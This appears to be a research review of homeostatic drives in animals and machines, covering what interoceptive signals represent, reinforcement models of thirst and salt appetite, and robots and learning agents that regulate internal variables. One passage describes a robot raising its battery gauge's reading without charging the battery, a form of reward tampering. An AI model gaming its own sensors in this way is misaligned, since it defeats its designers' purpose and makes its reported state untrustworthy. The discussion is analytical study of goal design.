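Barrett and Simmons (2015) argue that bodily feelings depend heavily on prediction. In their model, the brain regions that control the internal organs also predict how the body is about to feel. These regions lack a fully developed version of the cell layer that amplifies incoming signals elsewhere in the cortex, so errors should correct their predictions only slowly. Barrett and Simmons conclude that interoceptive perception is "largely a construction of beliefs", which the body's actual state keeps in check. They cite an imaging study in which higher blood glucose weakened the middle insula's response to pictures of food, but not the front insula's. In their model, bodily signals arrive in the middle insula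 and predictions originate in the front.

That result is consistent with the model but doesn't establish it. A year later, Seth and Friston acknowledged that direct evidence for interoceptive inference was still missing. *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* has since reported that brain imaging confirms the process. Even if the details are wrong, the robot example shows that an engineer could build such a system, and that its drive would depend on its world model.

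The setpoint can also depend on the model. In Seth and Friston's account, the brain regulates blood pressure by predicting a level, which serves as the setpoint, and reflexes then act to remove the difference between that prediction and the signal from the body. How much this matters depends on the variable. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* contrasts blood oxygenation, which has to stay within tight limits whatever the animal is doing, with blood pressure, which has to vary with the situation. A drive with a fixed setpoint, like the one for oxygen, depends less on the world model, so changing the model disturbs it less.

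Machine designs differ in how much their internal signals depend on the world model. Candia-Rivera makes estimates of internal variables the primary reward signal and allows for error in those estimates. An ordinary battery gauge also infers the charge, but it uses a small fixed model of the battery that stays the same when the robot redraws its map. Problems arise when a single model predicts both the rooms and the battery. But a robot that kept the two separate would ignore good evidence about its battery, such as knowing that it has spent an hour on a working charger.

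An estimate can also be inaccurate and still serve its purpose. Seth and Friston suggest that models of the body should be geared towards control rather than accuracy, although good control requires a fairly good model. Many cars' fuel gauges show empty while a few litres remain, which helps most drivers.

### Is the drive about the charge, the voltage or the gauge?

The claim that a reading "tracks the charge" needs a defence, because the reading depends just as much on the battery's voltage. Philosophers face the same problem with animals. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark moving specks, most of which are flies. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the frog's retina, and the image triggers a signal in the frog's brain. The *distality problem* is to explain why that signal represents the fly and not the light or the retinal image, when all three cause it. In the robot,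 the corresponding chain runs from the charge to the voltage to the gauge's output.

The answer determines what counts as an error. If a reading of 80 means "whatever makes the gauge show 80", a jammed gauge is never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys theories that allow for error by tying what a signal represents to its function, usually understood as what evolution or learning selected it to do. A jammed gauge is then wrong because it isn't performing its function, though the theories differ on what that function is.

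Fred Dretske held that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. He saw a problem with this view in some ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets steer them down towards mud with little oxygen. A nearby bar magnet can lead them up to their death. This is a misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and nothing about the bacteria determines which function the magnets have. Dretske's solution requires an animal that has several ways of detecting the same thing and can learn new ones without limit. No fixed list of nearby stimuli then covers everything that could trigger the signal, so the distant object is the only stable candidate for what the signal represents.

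By this reasoning, if the robot's drive is fed by a single voltage sensor, it isn't determinately about either charge or voltage. If the robot also measures the current flowing in and out, detects when its motors turn sluggishly, and can learn further signs of a low battery, its drive is about charge. Philosophers dispute whether learning solves the problem, but Garson defends Dretske's answer in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*

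Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the system that uses the signal. She holds that a signal represents the condition that must hold for that part to do its job in the normal way. The job of the frog's tongue mechanism is to feed the frog, which light and retinal images can't do, so the signal means that food is there. The battery reading goes to a routine whose job is to keep the robot running, so on her theory the reading is about stored energy.

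Karen Neander argues that a signal represents what the sensor has the function of responding to. A gauge responds to voltage as a means of responding to charge, not the other way round, so its reading represents charge. But she also requires the sensor to be causally sensitive to what it represents. A frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value, so on her account the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is there.

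Millikan's and Neander's theories agree about the battery but differ about the replaced processor. The routine that reads the thermometer is meant to prevent damage, so on Millikan's theory a reading of 70 could mean that the processor is as hot as it can safely be. That becomes false when the new processor is installed. On Neander's theory, 70 means only 70 degrees, because a thermometer can't respond to a processor's tolerance for heat. The reading is still true, and the error is in the setpoint.

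Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's theory does not solve the distality problem. In one of his cases, as Garson recounts it, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads have evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. The toad's eye responds to red as a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's theory seems to make the signal about potassium, the kind of hidden property she wanted to exclude. Schulte requires a *constancy mechanism*, which keeps a signal steady while the sensory input varies, as when a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches. By this test, a plain voltmeter represents a battery's voltage, while a gauge that corrects for the drop in voltage under heavy load and in the cold represents its charge. Garson replies that constancy is just one way of having many routes to the same thing, so Dretske's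 more general condition already covers it.

All four theories deal with signals that report something, but a drive may be closer to a desire. David Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing. Two selection processes shape a robot that learns. Its designer installed the drive because it keeps batteries charged, so the desire is for charge. But the learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a better *reading*, so by the same standard the desires it produces are for readings. The two answers are hard to tell apart as long as the charge and the reading rise together.

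Matthen goes further, arguing that hunger is simply a desire to eat, which serves the body's energy balance without indicating an energy level. The equivalent for a robot would be a desire to dock. This desire would be less stable than a charge goal, because the agent has to find something in its new ontology that counts as a dock. Kononova (2025), in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, finds that hunger, thirst and pain do not fit a purely descriptive account, a purely commanding one, or a simple combination of the two. A drive may therefore not have a single content that either survives a change of world-model or doesn't.

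### What happens when the agent learns the difference

None of these theories changes what an agent does. Paul Pietroski illustrates this with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in the kimu means that no snorf are around. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk over to it.

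A robot likewise acts on whatever its program computes. Suppose it learns that its battery gauge infers charge from voltage, and that it can raise the measured voltage without charging the battery. If its goal is a function of the reading, it has found another way to achieve the goal, even if everyone agrees that the reading represents charge. If its program instead scores plans by the charge its world model predicts, it has found a reason to trust the gauge less and look for other evidence. But a goal about the charge itself, unlike one about readings, may need translating after an ontology change.

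Having several independent ways to measure charge would help the robot protect its battery and keep its goal through such a change. This satisfies Dretske's condition for a drive that is about charge, and it comes close to the condition in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on when a concept carries over to a new model.

### The case for internal goals despite these failures

The best argument for grounding goals in internal signals is that an agent's body changes less often than its model of the world. A learning agent may revise that model every day and keep the same battery for years. Lee and colleagues point out that a boundary such as the skin also shields internal variables from many external changes.

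Changes to the body are also easier to notice and repair than changes to the ontology. Somebody has to install a new chip, and its data sheet gives the temperature at which it fails, whereas an ontology can change during learning without anyone noticing. A robot may have five gauges, and each needs only a calibration curve, which is a translation map for a single number. An engineer can check a temperature gauge's curve against a reference thermometer, but has no comparable way to check a translation between two ontologies with thousands of states.

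Some hardware makes the repair unnecessary. Many Intel processors report their temperature as a number of degrees below the chip's own limit. A goal of staying 20 degrees below that limit keeps its purpose when the chip is replaced, because the new chip's readings are measured from its own limit.

Calibration restores only the tracking, so someone still has to check that the setpoint suits the new hardware. In animals, natural selection adjusts setpoints over many generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although they descend from limbs selected for flying. A robot's setpoints undergo a similar revision only if its designers arrange for it.

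The defence is strongest for a robot with one body and a maintenance crew. It is much weaker for software in data centres, where an operator may move a program between different machines several times a day, so the program's body may change more often than its theory. It is weaker still for an agent that designs its own hardware, since each improvement to its body can make an old setpoint wrong.

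## Do animals' bodily drives depend on what they believe about the world?

Thirst must depend partly on what an animal believes about the world, not only on internal readings, because water takes time to pass from the gut into the blood. An animal that learned only from changes in its blood would struggle to tell which of its recent actions had helped. Keramati and Gutkin deal with this delay by giving every outcome two values. K is the outcome's true effect on the body, such as the amount of water it adds. K̂ is the animal's immediate estimate of that effect, based on taste and smell.

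The true effect changes the internal state:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + Kₜ

The estimate determines the reward:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ + K̂ₜ)

If an animal is 6 units short of water and receives 2, its deficit falls to 4 whether or not it notices the water. With the same squared drive as the battery robot, it gets a reward of 20 if it estimates its deficit correctly and 0 if it doesn't notice that it has received any water.

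### Water by mouth and by tube

Keramati and Gutkin based this distinction on an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. He trained two groups of thirsty animals to peck a green key for water by mouth, then disconnected it and introduced a yellow key. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach in the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that could drink switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed as their thirst faded. The animals with the tube never took to the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well.

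McFarland also varied how much of the water arrived by mouth and how much by tube. The animals stopped pecking after the same total regardless of the split. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that gets half its water by each route learns to expect 0.5 units from a peck that delivers 1. It pecks more slowly than an agent that drinks all its water, but stops at the same total.

The simulation doesn't explain why water in the stomach goes unnoticed, because Keramati and Gutkin set K̂ to zero for the tube. Zero would be wrong for some nutrients. In a 2008 experiment that they cite, de Araujo and colleagues found that mice with no working sense of sweetness still came to prefer sugar water, so the gut can also contribute to K̂. McFarland's result shows that reward and satiation can occur separately, but not that reward always depends on taste and smell.

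### When the estimate is wrong

Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so its K is zero for an animal that needs energy. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek it because the sweetness makes K̂ too high. They prove that the best reward-seeking behaviour also keeps the body stable, but the proof requires K̂ to be right on average, and an animal that lived on saccharin would keep getting rewards while it starved.

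They also model foods so palatable that animals overeat them, by adding a bonus T to the reward. With a squared-deviation drive, a bonus of 4 on a food that provides 2 units has the same effect on behaviour as a setpoint raised by 1 unit or an internal reading that is 1 unit too low. Someone who watches only what the animal eats cannot tell these three faults apart.

Experience can correct K̂. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, use the rule

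K̂ₜ = K̂ₜ₋₁ + ε(Kₜ − K̂ₜ₋₁)

where ε is a learning rate. If ε is 0.1 and the estimate for saccharin starts at 2, ten tastings without calories bring it down to about 0.7. This fits a result from Beeler and colleagues, whose 2012 paper reports that taste without nutrition does not keep food reinforcing. Duriez and colleagues start K̂ for salt above zero, because rats have a dopamine response to their very first salt infusion, before they can have learned what salt does for them.

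Rats that are short of sodium seek out strong salt solutions that they normally avoid. If they have no experience of lithium chloride, they like it as much as sodium chloride, because the nerve fibres that respond to the taste of sodium also respond to lithium. They prefer both to potassium chloride, which doesn't trigger those fibres. Lithium doesn't correct a sodium deficit, so the rats are making a mistake, but it comes from their sense of taste rather than their world model.

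### Can a label change a hormone?

A food's printed label, unlike its taste or smell, can affect the body only through what a person believes. *Mind Over Milkshakes* (Crum, Corbin and colleagues, 2011) tested whether labels affect ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases when it is empty. Ghrelin travels through the blood to the brain and promotes hunger, so it is roughly like a low-fuel reading.

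Forty-six people drank the same 380-calorie milkshake twice, a week apart, after fasting overnight. The label described an "indulgent" 620-calorie shake one time and a "sensible" 140-calorie shake the other. The researchers took blood before participants saw the label, after they rated it, and about 20 minutes after they finished the drink. Ghrelin fell steeply after the "indulgent" shake but stayed flat or rose slightly after the "sensible" one. The ghrelin response differed significantly between the two labels after drinking (p = 0.02) but not before drinking (p = 0.34).

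Participants' reported hunger did not differ between the two shakes. Tomiyama and Mann (2011), in *Commentary on Crum, Corbin, Brownell, and Salovey (2011)*, point out that if ghrelin drives hunger, a steeper fall in ghrelin should have come with a larger fall in hunger. They add that such mismatches are common, and that people's ratings of their stress often don't match their stress hormone levels. Crum and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the mismatch, since they asked about hunger ten minutes before each blood sample.

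The closest repeat of the experiment found almost the reverse. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2022) gave 50 people a 380-calorie breakfast of granola and yogurt labelled as either 500 or 250 calories. The label had no detectable effect on ghrelin or on two gut hormones that signal fullness. Participants reported feeling fuller after the breakfast labelled as 500 calories, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. That was the only significant result among 15 comparisons of appetite ratings, so it could easily be chance.

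This replication is inconclusive. Only 38 participants had complete ghrelin results, and the uncertainty is wide enough that ghrelin could have fallen about 4 units more steeply under the "indulgent" label, compared with an average fall of 8 to 10 units. The labels were also more alike than those in the milkshake experiment. But Crum and colleagues' result was not strong to begin with, so even one failure to replicate it should lower confidence in it considerably.

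Experiments with placebos also suggest that beliefs change feelings more reliably than they change ghrelin. In *Satiety-enhancing placebo intervention decreases selective attention to food cues*, a suggestion of fullness left ghrelin unchanged, though each group had only 10 to 12 people. In *Expectation shapes hunger and craving*, Al-Awan, Prinea and Skvortsova (2026) gave 126 people fake nerve stimulation. On a 100-point scale, hunger rose about 10 points more in people told the stimulation would make them hungry than in a control group. A suggestion of reduced hunger had no clear effect compared with the control group, and neither suggestion changed which foods people chose. Some participants may have reported what they thought they ought to feel. However, Al-Awan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a suggestion of hunger raised ghrelin but not reported hunger.

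Beliefs may affect other parts of the body's chemistry. Watson and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Cassady and colleagues led people to believe that a drink would turn solid in the stomach or that a solid food would turn liquid. People who expected a liquid felt hungrier afterwards and released less insulin. In *Glucose metabolism responds to perceived sugar intake more than actual sugar intake* (2020), Park, Pagnini and Langer gave 30 people with type 2 diabetes two identical drinks containing 62 grams of sugar. One label listed 0 grams of sugar and the other 124. In the first 20 minutes, blood glucose rose about 9 milligrams per decilitre more with the high-sugar label.

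Park and colleagues' title claims too much, because every drink contained the same amount of sugar and the experiment therefore could not compare the effect of believed sugar with that of actual sugar. If the effect is real, it is more radical than a change in ghrelin. Ghrelin signals the state of the body's energy supply, while blood glucose is part of that supply, so the belief would have changed the internal variable itself. The rats that learned to warm themselves before an ethanol injection also changed an internal variable because of a prediction, but their response opposed the expected disturbance. In Park and colleagues' experiment, blood glucose moved in the direction the expected sugar would have moved it.

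### A racing heart in safe and risky places

In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) manipulated the bodies of mice rather than their beliefs. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the mice's heart muscle. Each mouse wore a vest with a small LED that shone through the skin of its chest, and each flash triggered a heartbeat. During the tests, the light drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein.

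Sixteen mice of each type could move between two sides of a chamber, and the light flashed on only one side. The mice with racing hearts didn't avoid that side, which suggests that the fast heartbeat was not unpleasant in itself. But on a raised maze with walled and exposed arms, the same mice spent less time in the exposed arms than the controls did.

Another test used thirsty mice that had learned to press a lever for water, eight with racing hearts and eight controls. The two groups behaved alike when every press delivered water. When 10 per cent of presses delivered a mild shock instead, the controls pressed almost as much as before, but the mice with racing hearts pressed much less, and three of them stopped before the session ended. The controls cut back only when the researchers raised the proportion of shocks to 30 per cent.

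The posterior insula, a brain region that processes signals from the body, was necessary for this effect. When Hsueh and colleagues silenced it in six mice with racing hearts, all six finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with only one of six without the silencing. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made no difference. Silencing the insula did not make mice bolder when their hearts beat normally, so it had not simply removed their fear.

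The same bodily signal therefore had different effects depending on the situation, and in the lever task the mice had to learn from shocks that the situation was risky. But a fast heartbeat differs from a need such as thirst. The mice did not try to escape the light and bring their heart rate back down, as they would if they had a drive to keep it near a setpoint. The experiment is evidence that context changes what an animal does about a bodily signal, but not that it changes the drive itself.

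### A repellent cue becomes attractive

Sodium allows a more direct test, because experimenters can create a need the animal has never had. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) notes that laboratory animals eat so much salt that they almost never run short of it.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with metal levers that slid briefly into the cage. One lever came before a squirt of sugar water into the rat's mouth, and another before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that made them short of sodium for the first time in their lives, and presented the salt lever again without any salt water. The rats jumped on the lever and gnawed it, although they had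 only ever found such salty water disgusting.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula can account for this if the rat has learned what the lever predicts. Suppose K̂ for the salt is 2 units and the drive is again squared. The expected reward is then −4 for a rat with enough sodium and 20 for a rat 6 units short, even though both rats make the same prediction about the lever.

A rat that had stored only the value −4 for the lever would still have kept away, since it had learned nothing new about the lever. Some theories multiply a stored value by a factor that reflects the animal's bodily state. This explains why food cues become more attractive to a hungry animal, but no positive factor can turn −4 into a positive number. The rat must have recalculated the lever's value from what it expected and what its body needed. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the general idea to Frederick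 Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue's attractiveness depends on the animal's current bodily state.

Zhang and colleagues had already described the same reversal for sounds, sights, and sour or bitter tastes that animals had learned to associate with salt.

In this case the rat wanted salt because its body was short of sodium, and it looked for the salt where its learned model predicted it would be. A rat with the same sodium deficit that had wrongly learned which lever came before the salt would presumably have gnawed the wrong lever.

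### How an innate signal could attach to new concepts

Evolution can equip a rat to react to salt on its tongue but not to metal levers, because each rat develops its own concept of a lever during its life, and genes cannot specify in advance which brain cells will represent it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a solution in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He worked out an early version in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), an essay about the sodium experiment.

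Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, builds the world model from scratch during the animal's life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does what the genes specify. It receives signals such as the taste of salt and the level of sodium in the body, but it has no direct access to what a pattern of activity in the world model means.

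Small predictors connect the world model to the steering subsystem. When the lever appears, it activates a pattern in the rat's world model, and a predictor uses that pattern to predict whether the rat is about to taste salt. A few seconds later the salt arrives or doesn't, and the predictor adjusts its connections to reduce its error. After enough trials, the lever alone produces the prediction "salt soon". The steering subsystem combines this prediction with the rat's current sodium level, so approaching the lever is aversive when the rat has plenty of sodium and attractive when it is short of it.

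This mechanism also works when the world model acquires new concepts, and the steering subsystem doesn't need any information about the change. A rat might at first lump both levers together as "metal thing". Salt follows half the time, so the predictor gives it a probability of about 0.5. When the rat starts to distinguish the two levers, the predictor receives a different pattern for each, and further squirts of salt and sugar train it to output nearly 1 for the salt lever and nearly 0 for the sugar lever.

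The predictor serves the same purpose as de Blanc's translation map, but it doesn't need the old model because it learns from the innate signal itself. This learning takes time and experience, and until the salt has followed the new pattern often enough, the drive may attach to the wrong thing.

A predictor can also be perfectly accurate about a misleading signal. If it learns to predict sweetness, saccharin's lack of calories will never show up as an error, because saccharin really is sweet. Correcting the mistake of treating sweetness as energy requires another signal, such as one from the gut, that indicates whether any energy arrived.

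Byrnes's account is a hypothesis. It fits the sodium experiment well, but he developed it with that experiment in mind, so the fit is weak evidence. Keramati and Gutkin's formula explains the same behaviour without specifying which parts of the brain produce it. The circuitry is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depends on the animal's sodium balance, as one would expect if a bodily signal set the value of salt. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a major target of those neurons, did not reduce the appetite for salt.

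### Which parts does belief leave alone?

The parts of a drive closest to the body seem to be the least affected by what the animal believes. McFarland's animals stopped after the same total amount of water whether or not they had noticed it arriving. Robinson and Berridge's rats wanted salt when they were short of it, even though everything they had learned about it was bad. The animals' beliefs did not determine whether they had a need in either case.

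Beliefs influence what an animal does about a bodily need much more than they influence the need itself. They determine what the animal expects an action to do, and which levers, foods and places it seeks out to satisfy the drive. In people, beliefs probably also change reported hunger a little. It is unclear whether they change the hormones that signal the body's needs, and the evidence that they change ghrelin is weak.

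A designer could give a machine the same division and improve on it in one respect. A battery gauge responds within minutes, so a robot's reward can use the measured gain in charge, K, instead of an estimate based on the charger's appearance. A dead charger would then give the robot no reward, even if it looked promising. The robot would still need predictions to choose where to go, but it would correct them after each visit.

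This advantage disappears when the effects are slow. Fast charging can shorten a battery's life, and a heavy load can wear out a joint, but the damage may take months to show. A robot that must learn to avoid such damage needs an estimate of it as it happens, and a poor estimate could make a harmful action look harmless for years.

The sodium experiment is also relevant to what a machine should store. A robot that remembers only how rewarding a charger was when its battery was full will undervalue that charger when the battery is nearly flat. If it instead remembers how much charge the charger supplies, it can work out the value from its current gauge reading, even at charge levels it has never experienced. Rats' genes keep the sodium signal separate from the learned model, but a neural network that learns its world model and its estimates of bodily need together has no such separation unless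 its designer builds one in.

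## Do machines with internal drives adapt when the outside changes?

In the sodium experiment, the rats' bodies changed while the world around them stayed the same. Most experiments on machines do the reverse. Researchers build an agent that regulates something inside itself, change its senses or surroundings, and see whether it recovers. The results are the nearest thing to a test of what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its ontology, though the researchers were not asking that question.

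### Robots with swapped eyes

In 1962 the psychologist J. G. Taylor described a person who adapted to glasses that distorted his visual field. Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), tried something similar with simulated robots. Each robot had light sensors on its left and right, and a small neural network that steered it towards lights. A neuron's connections changed only when its activity left a permitted range, and they kept changing until it returned. Di Paolo took the idea from Ashby, but the variable to be kept in range was a neuron's activity instead of blood pressure.

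Di Paolo evolved the networks by copying the best-scoring ones with small random changes over many generations. A robot scored well if it approached lights and kept its neurons in range. The robots evolved with normal vision only. Di Paolo then swapped left and right, so that a light on the left registered on the right, and the robots could no longer reach the lights. This failure usually pushed neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots reached lights again. They also eventually recovered from large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

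A neuron's activity has no natural connection with lights, so settling the neurons need not bring the behaviour back. According to *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007), it does so only in some of the evolved robots. In those robots, evolution has linked the neurons' stability to the task, so failure pushes the neurons out of their range and they settle only when the robot succeeds again. Without that link, the neurons could settle while the robot drove in circles, or they might never leave their range, so nothing would start the repair.

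Di Paolo and Iizuka also describe a robot with two permitted ranges for each neuron, one for approaching lights of type A and one for type B. A random draw paired the ranges with the lights before evolution began, so the ranges acquired their meaning only through evolution.

Selection can strengthen the tie between internal stability and task success by also rewarding networks for going out of range whenever the robot isn't doing its task. Simulated vehicles with such networks coped much better with new disruptions to their bodies than vehicles selected only for being stable while they succeeded. The better networks also had a mechanism that kept their connections changing and stopped them from getting stuck at extreme values, so the selection rule may not explain all of the improvement.

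A robot that stops reaching its charger runs low on charge, whatever its evolutionary history. Charge is therefore a better internal variable than neural activity, at least when the task is recharging. But a robot whose task is delivering parcels can fail completely with a full battery.

Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, studied a robot with three neurons. It ran for 15,000 simulated seconds, and its light sensors swapped sides every 250 seconds. With the sensors in their normal positions, it reached lights throughout the run. When they first swapped, it mostly turned on the spot, and after 50 seconds it was still about 58 units from the light, no closer than when it started. It then improved steadily with swapped sensors over the first 10,000 seconds. By the end, it could reach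 lights with the sensors in either position, and it switched from one to the other without any neuron leaving its range.

For roughly the first 5,000 seconds, the robot was already getting better at finding lights, although its neurons' activity was moving back towards the permitted range but had not yet reached it.

This recovery is weaker evidence than Di Paolo's because Santos and colleagues selected for it. Their scoring rewarded a robot for failing with swapped sensors in the first half of its life and succeeding in the second half. The experiment is good evidence that three neurons can hold two ways of steering at once, but it provides little evidence about whether a robot that regulates its neurons can solve a problem that its evolution did not include.

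Similar recoveries have followed changes to the body. *Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (2015) reports that a robot with this type of controller found new ways to move after one of its legs broke.

### A classifier that regulates its own learning

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticises earlier "homeostatic" machines for regulating arbitrary numbers that their designers had labelled homeostatic. The machines worked just as well when those numbers left their range. Man, Damasio and Neven wanted a machine that could lose its ability to think if regulation failed, so they chose an internal variable that the machine needs in order to run. Such a variable is also harder to fake than a gauge reading.

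Man and colleagues' machine is a neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Its internal variable is its learning rate, which determines how much each example changes the network. If the rate is too low, the network learns slowly, and if it is too high, each example overwrites what the network learned before. Some digits raise the rate and others lower it, and the network can accept or reject a digit's effect. They compare this to a person who has to tell coffee from beer and must also drink something now and then to stay alert.

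The network trains on every image. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, it also regulates its rate:

1. It guesses which digit the current image shows.
2. If the guess is 5 to 9, the proposal is to raise the learning rate by a fixed step, one tenth of the starting rate. If the guess is 0 to 4, the proposal is to lower it by the same step.
3. It simulates training on the most recent images at the proposed rate, and measures how accurately it would then label those images.
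4. It does the same at the current rate.
5. If the proposed rate gives higher accuracy, the network accepts the digit and adopts that rate. Otherwise it keeps the current one.

Man and colleagues changed the network's environment by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After a swap of 0 and 9, for example, every image of a 0 was labeled "nine", and images that used to lower the learning rate now raised it. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly, running each 20 times.

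With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network was only slightly worse at up to about 10 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell nearly to chance, which is 10 per cent for ten digits, while the self-regulating network kept learning. When calm and stormy periods alternated, the self-regulating network raised its rate quickly in the storms but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may explain its relatively poor accuracy in later calm periods.

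The network's vulnerability probably did not produce this benefit. Man and colleagues argue that misreading a digit is dangerous for the network because the network will then mispredict the digit's effect. In their published pseudocode, however, the network's guess determines both the predicted effect and the actual one. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8 and accepts it, its learning rate rises exactly as predicted. The digits therefore only provide suggestions to raise or lower the learning rate, and the benefit comes from testing each suggestion on recent images. A network that tested random suggestions in the same way might do just as well. The random network in the experiment does not provide this comparison, because its learning rate changed at random without any such test.

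Man and colleagues also did not compare their network with standard optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the size of each update automatically. They argue that methods that accumulate information from past updates are unsuitable when the labels keep changing, which is a reason to expect Adam to struggle, but only an experiment could show that it does. A higher constant learning rate might also have coped with 500 swaps. The results cover only two sets of small, simple images.

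In this experiment, the learning rate has no setpoint, and the network evaluates each rate by how well its outputs match external labels. The goal is therefore not internally grounded in the way a charge goal is.

### A separate learner for each need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning normally combines all of an agent's needs into one drive. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared this with giving each need its own learner. Their simulated agents lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. Four internal variables started at 0.5, had setpoints of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. An agent could see only the nine squares around it and had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

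One type of agent had a single network rewarded for reducing the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for meeting a single need, which together had about as many adjustable parameters as the single network. Each small network scored the four possible moves, and the agent added up the scores and usually took the best move. The agent with four networks stabilised its needs sooner and did well with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network helps the others explore, since the one rewarded for getting water leads the agent to places the others' scores would not have led it.

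Halfway through, the researchers fixed one internal variable at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The agent with four learners kept the other three stable, but the agent with one learner did not and showed no clear recovery.

At least part of this difference probably comes from the reward formula. Dulberg and colleagues used Keramati and Gutkin's drive with n = 4 and m = 2, in which a large need damps the others. Suppose an agent reduces its water deficit from 2 units to 1 while its other needs are at their setpoints. Its reward is 4 − 1 = 3. If another variable is stuck 15 units above its setpoint, the same drink earns the single learner

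√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.033

The single learner's reward for drinking has shrunk by a factor of about 90, although drinking is as useful as before. In the other agent, the learner responsible for water still receives 3. With n = 2 and m = 1, the stuck variable would cancel out of the single learner's reward, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having several learners from the benefit of rewarding each need separately. The result still matters for design, because a jammed sensor could weaken a robot's other drives in the same way.

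Fixing an internal variable changes the agent's body, not its surroundings. A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), did change the surroundings and found that agents with separate learners were robust in environments that changed over time and coped well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes this to the extra exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

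In *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, several drives compete to control one simulated agent. The comfortable part of its arena gradually shrank to a thin strip along one edge. Over 50 runs, the agent's position closely followed the shifting temperature (correlation 0.96) without the agent neglecting its other needs. An agent can do this by following a temperature gradient it senses, without a model of where the warmth is.

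### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments test other kinds of change, though some of their internal signals have little to do with a body. In *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026), an agent searches a grid of 49 squares for food, which moves to another corner every 1,250 steps. The agent estimates the probability that it is in "pain" and subtracts a multiple of that estimate from its reward. It infers pain from whether its "happiness", another part of its reward, has just been negative. Over 5,000 steps, the best agent without pain was at the food for about 1,587 steps, compared with 3,102 for the best agent with a "normal" pain signal and 4,142 for the best with a "chronic" one.

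In this comparison, neither pain signal carried any information. The agents' happiness depended only on food, which counted as 1 when present and 0 when absent, so happiness was never negative. The normal pain estimate therefore settled at about 0.05 within a few steps and stayed there. In the chronic version, the painful and painless states produced each piece of evidence with the same probability, so no evidence could move the estimate from about 0.78. The best chronic agent gave food a weight of 0.7 and pain a weight of 0.9. Its reward was about 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0 at the food and −0.7 everywhere else.

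The agents with pain therefore received a constant penalty at every step. This encourages exploration if the learner's estimates start at zero, because places it has searched without success look worse than places it hasn't tried. Petrowski and Gašić compare the chronic signal to a constant deduction. In another comparison, happiness depended on the agent's expectations, so the normal signal could respond to disappointment, but the constant signal still did better (4,198 steps at the food against 3,896). This is evidence that exploration helps when food moves, but it doesn't show that sensing an internal state helps.

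Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, proposes an agent whose learning rate rises with "stress", a running average of how much worse things have gone than the agent expected. In one proposed test, the agent balances a pole on a cart. After 500 attempts, gravity jumps from 9.8 to 30 and the pole's mass doubles, so the old way of balancing no longer works. Tiwari hypothesises that such agents will adapt better than standard ones. Candia-Rivera likewise recommends that an agent's estimates of its internal state influence how it explores and sets goals.

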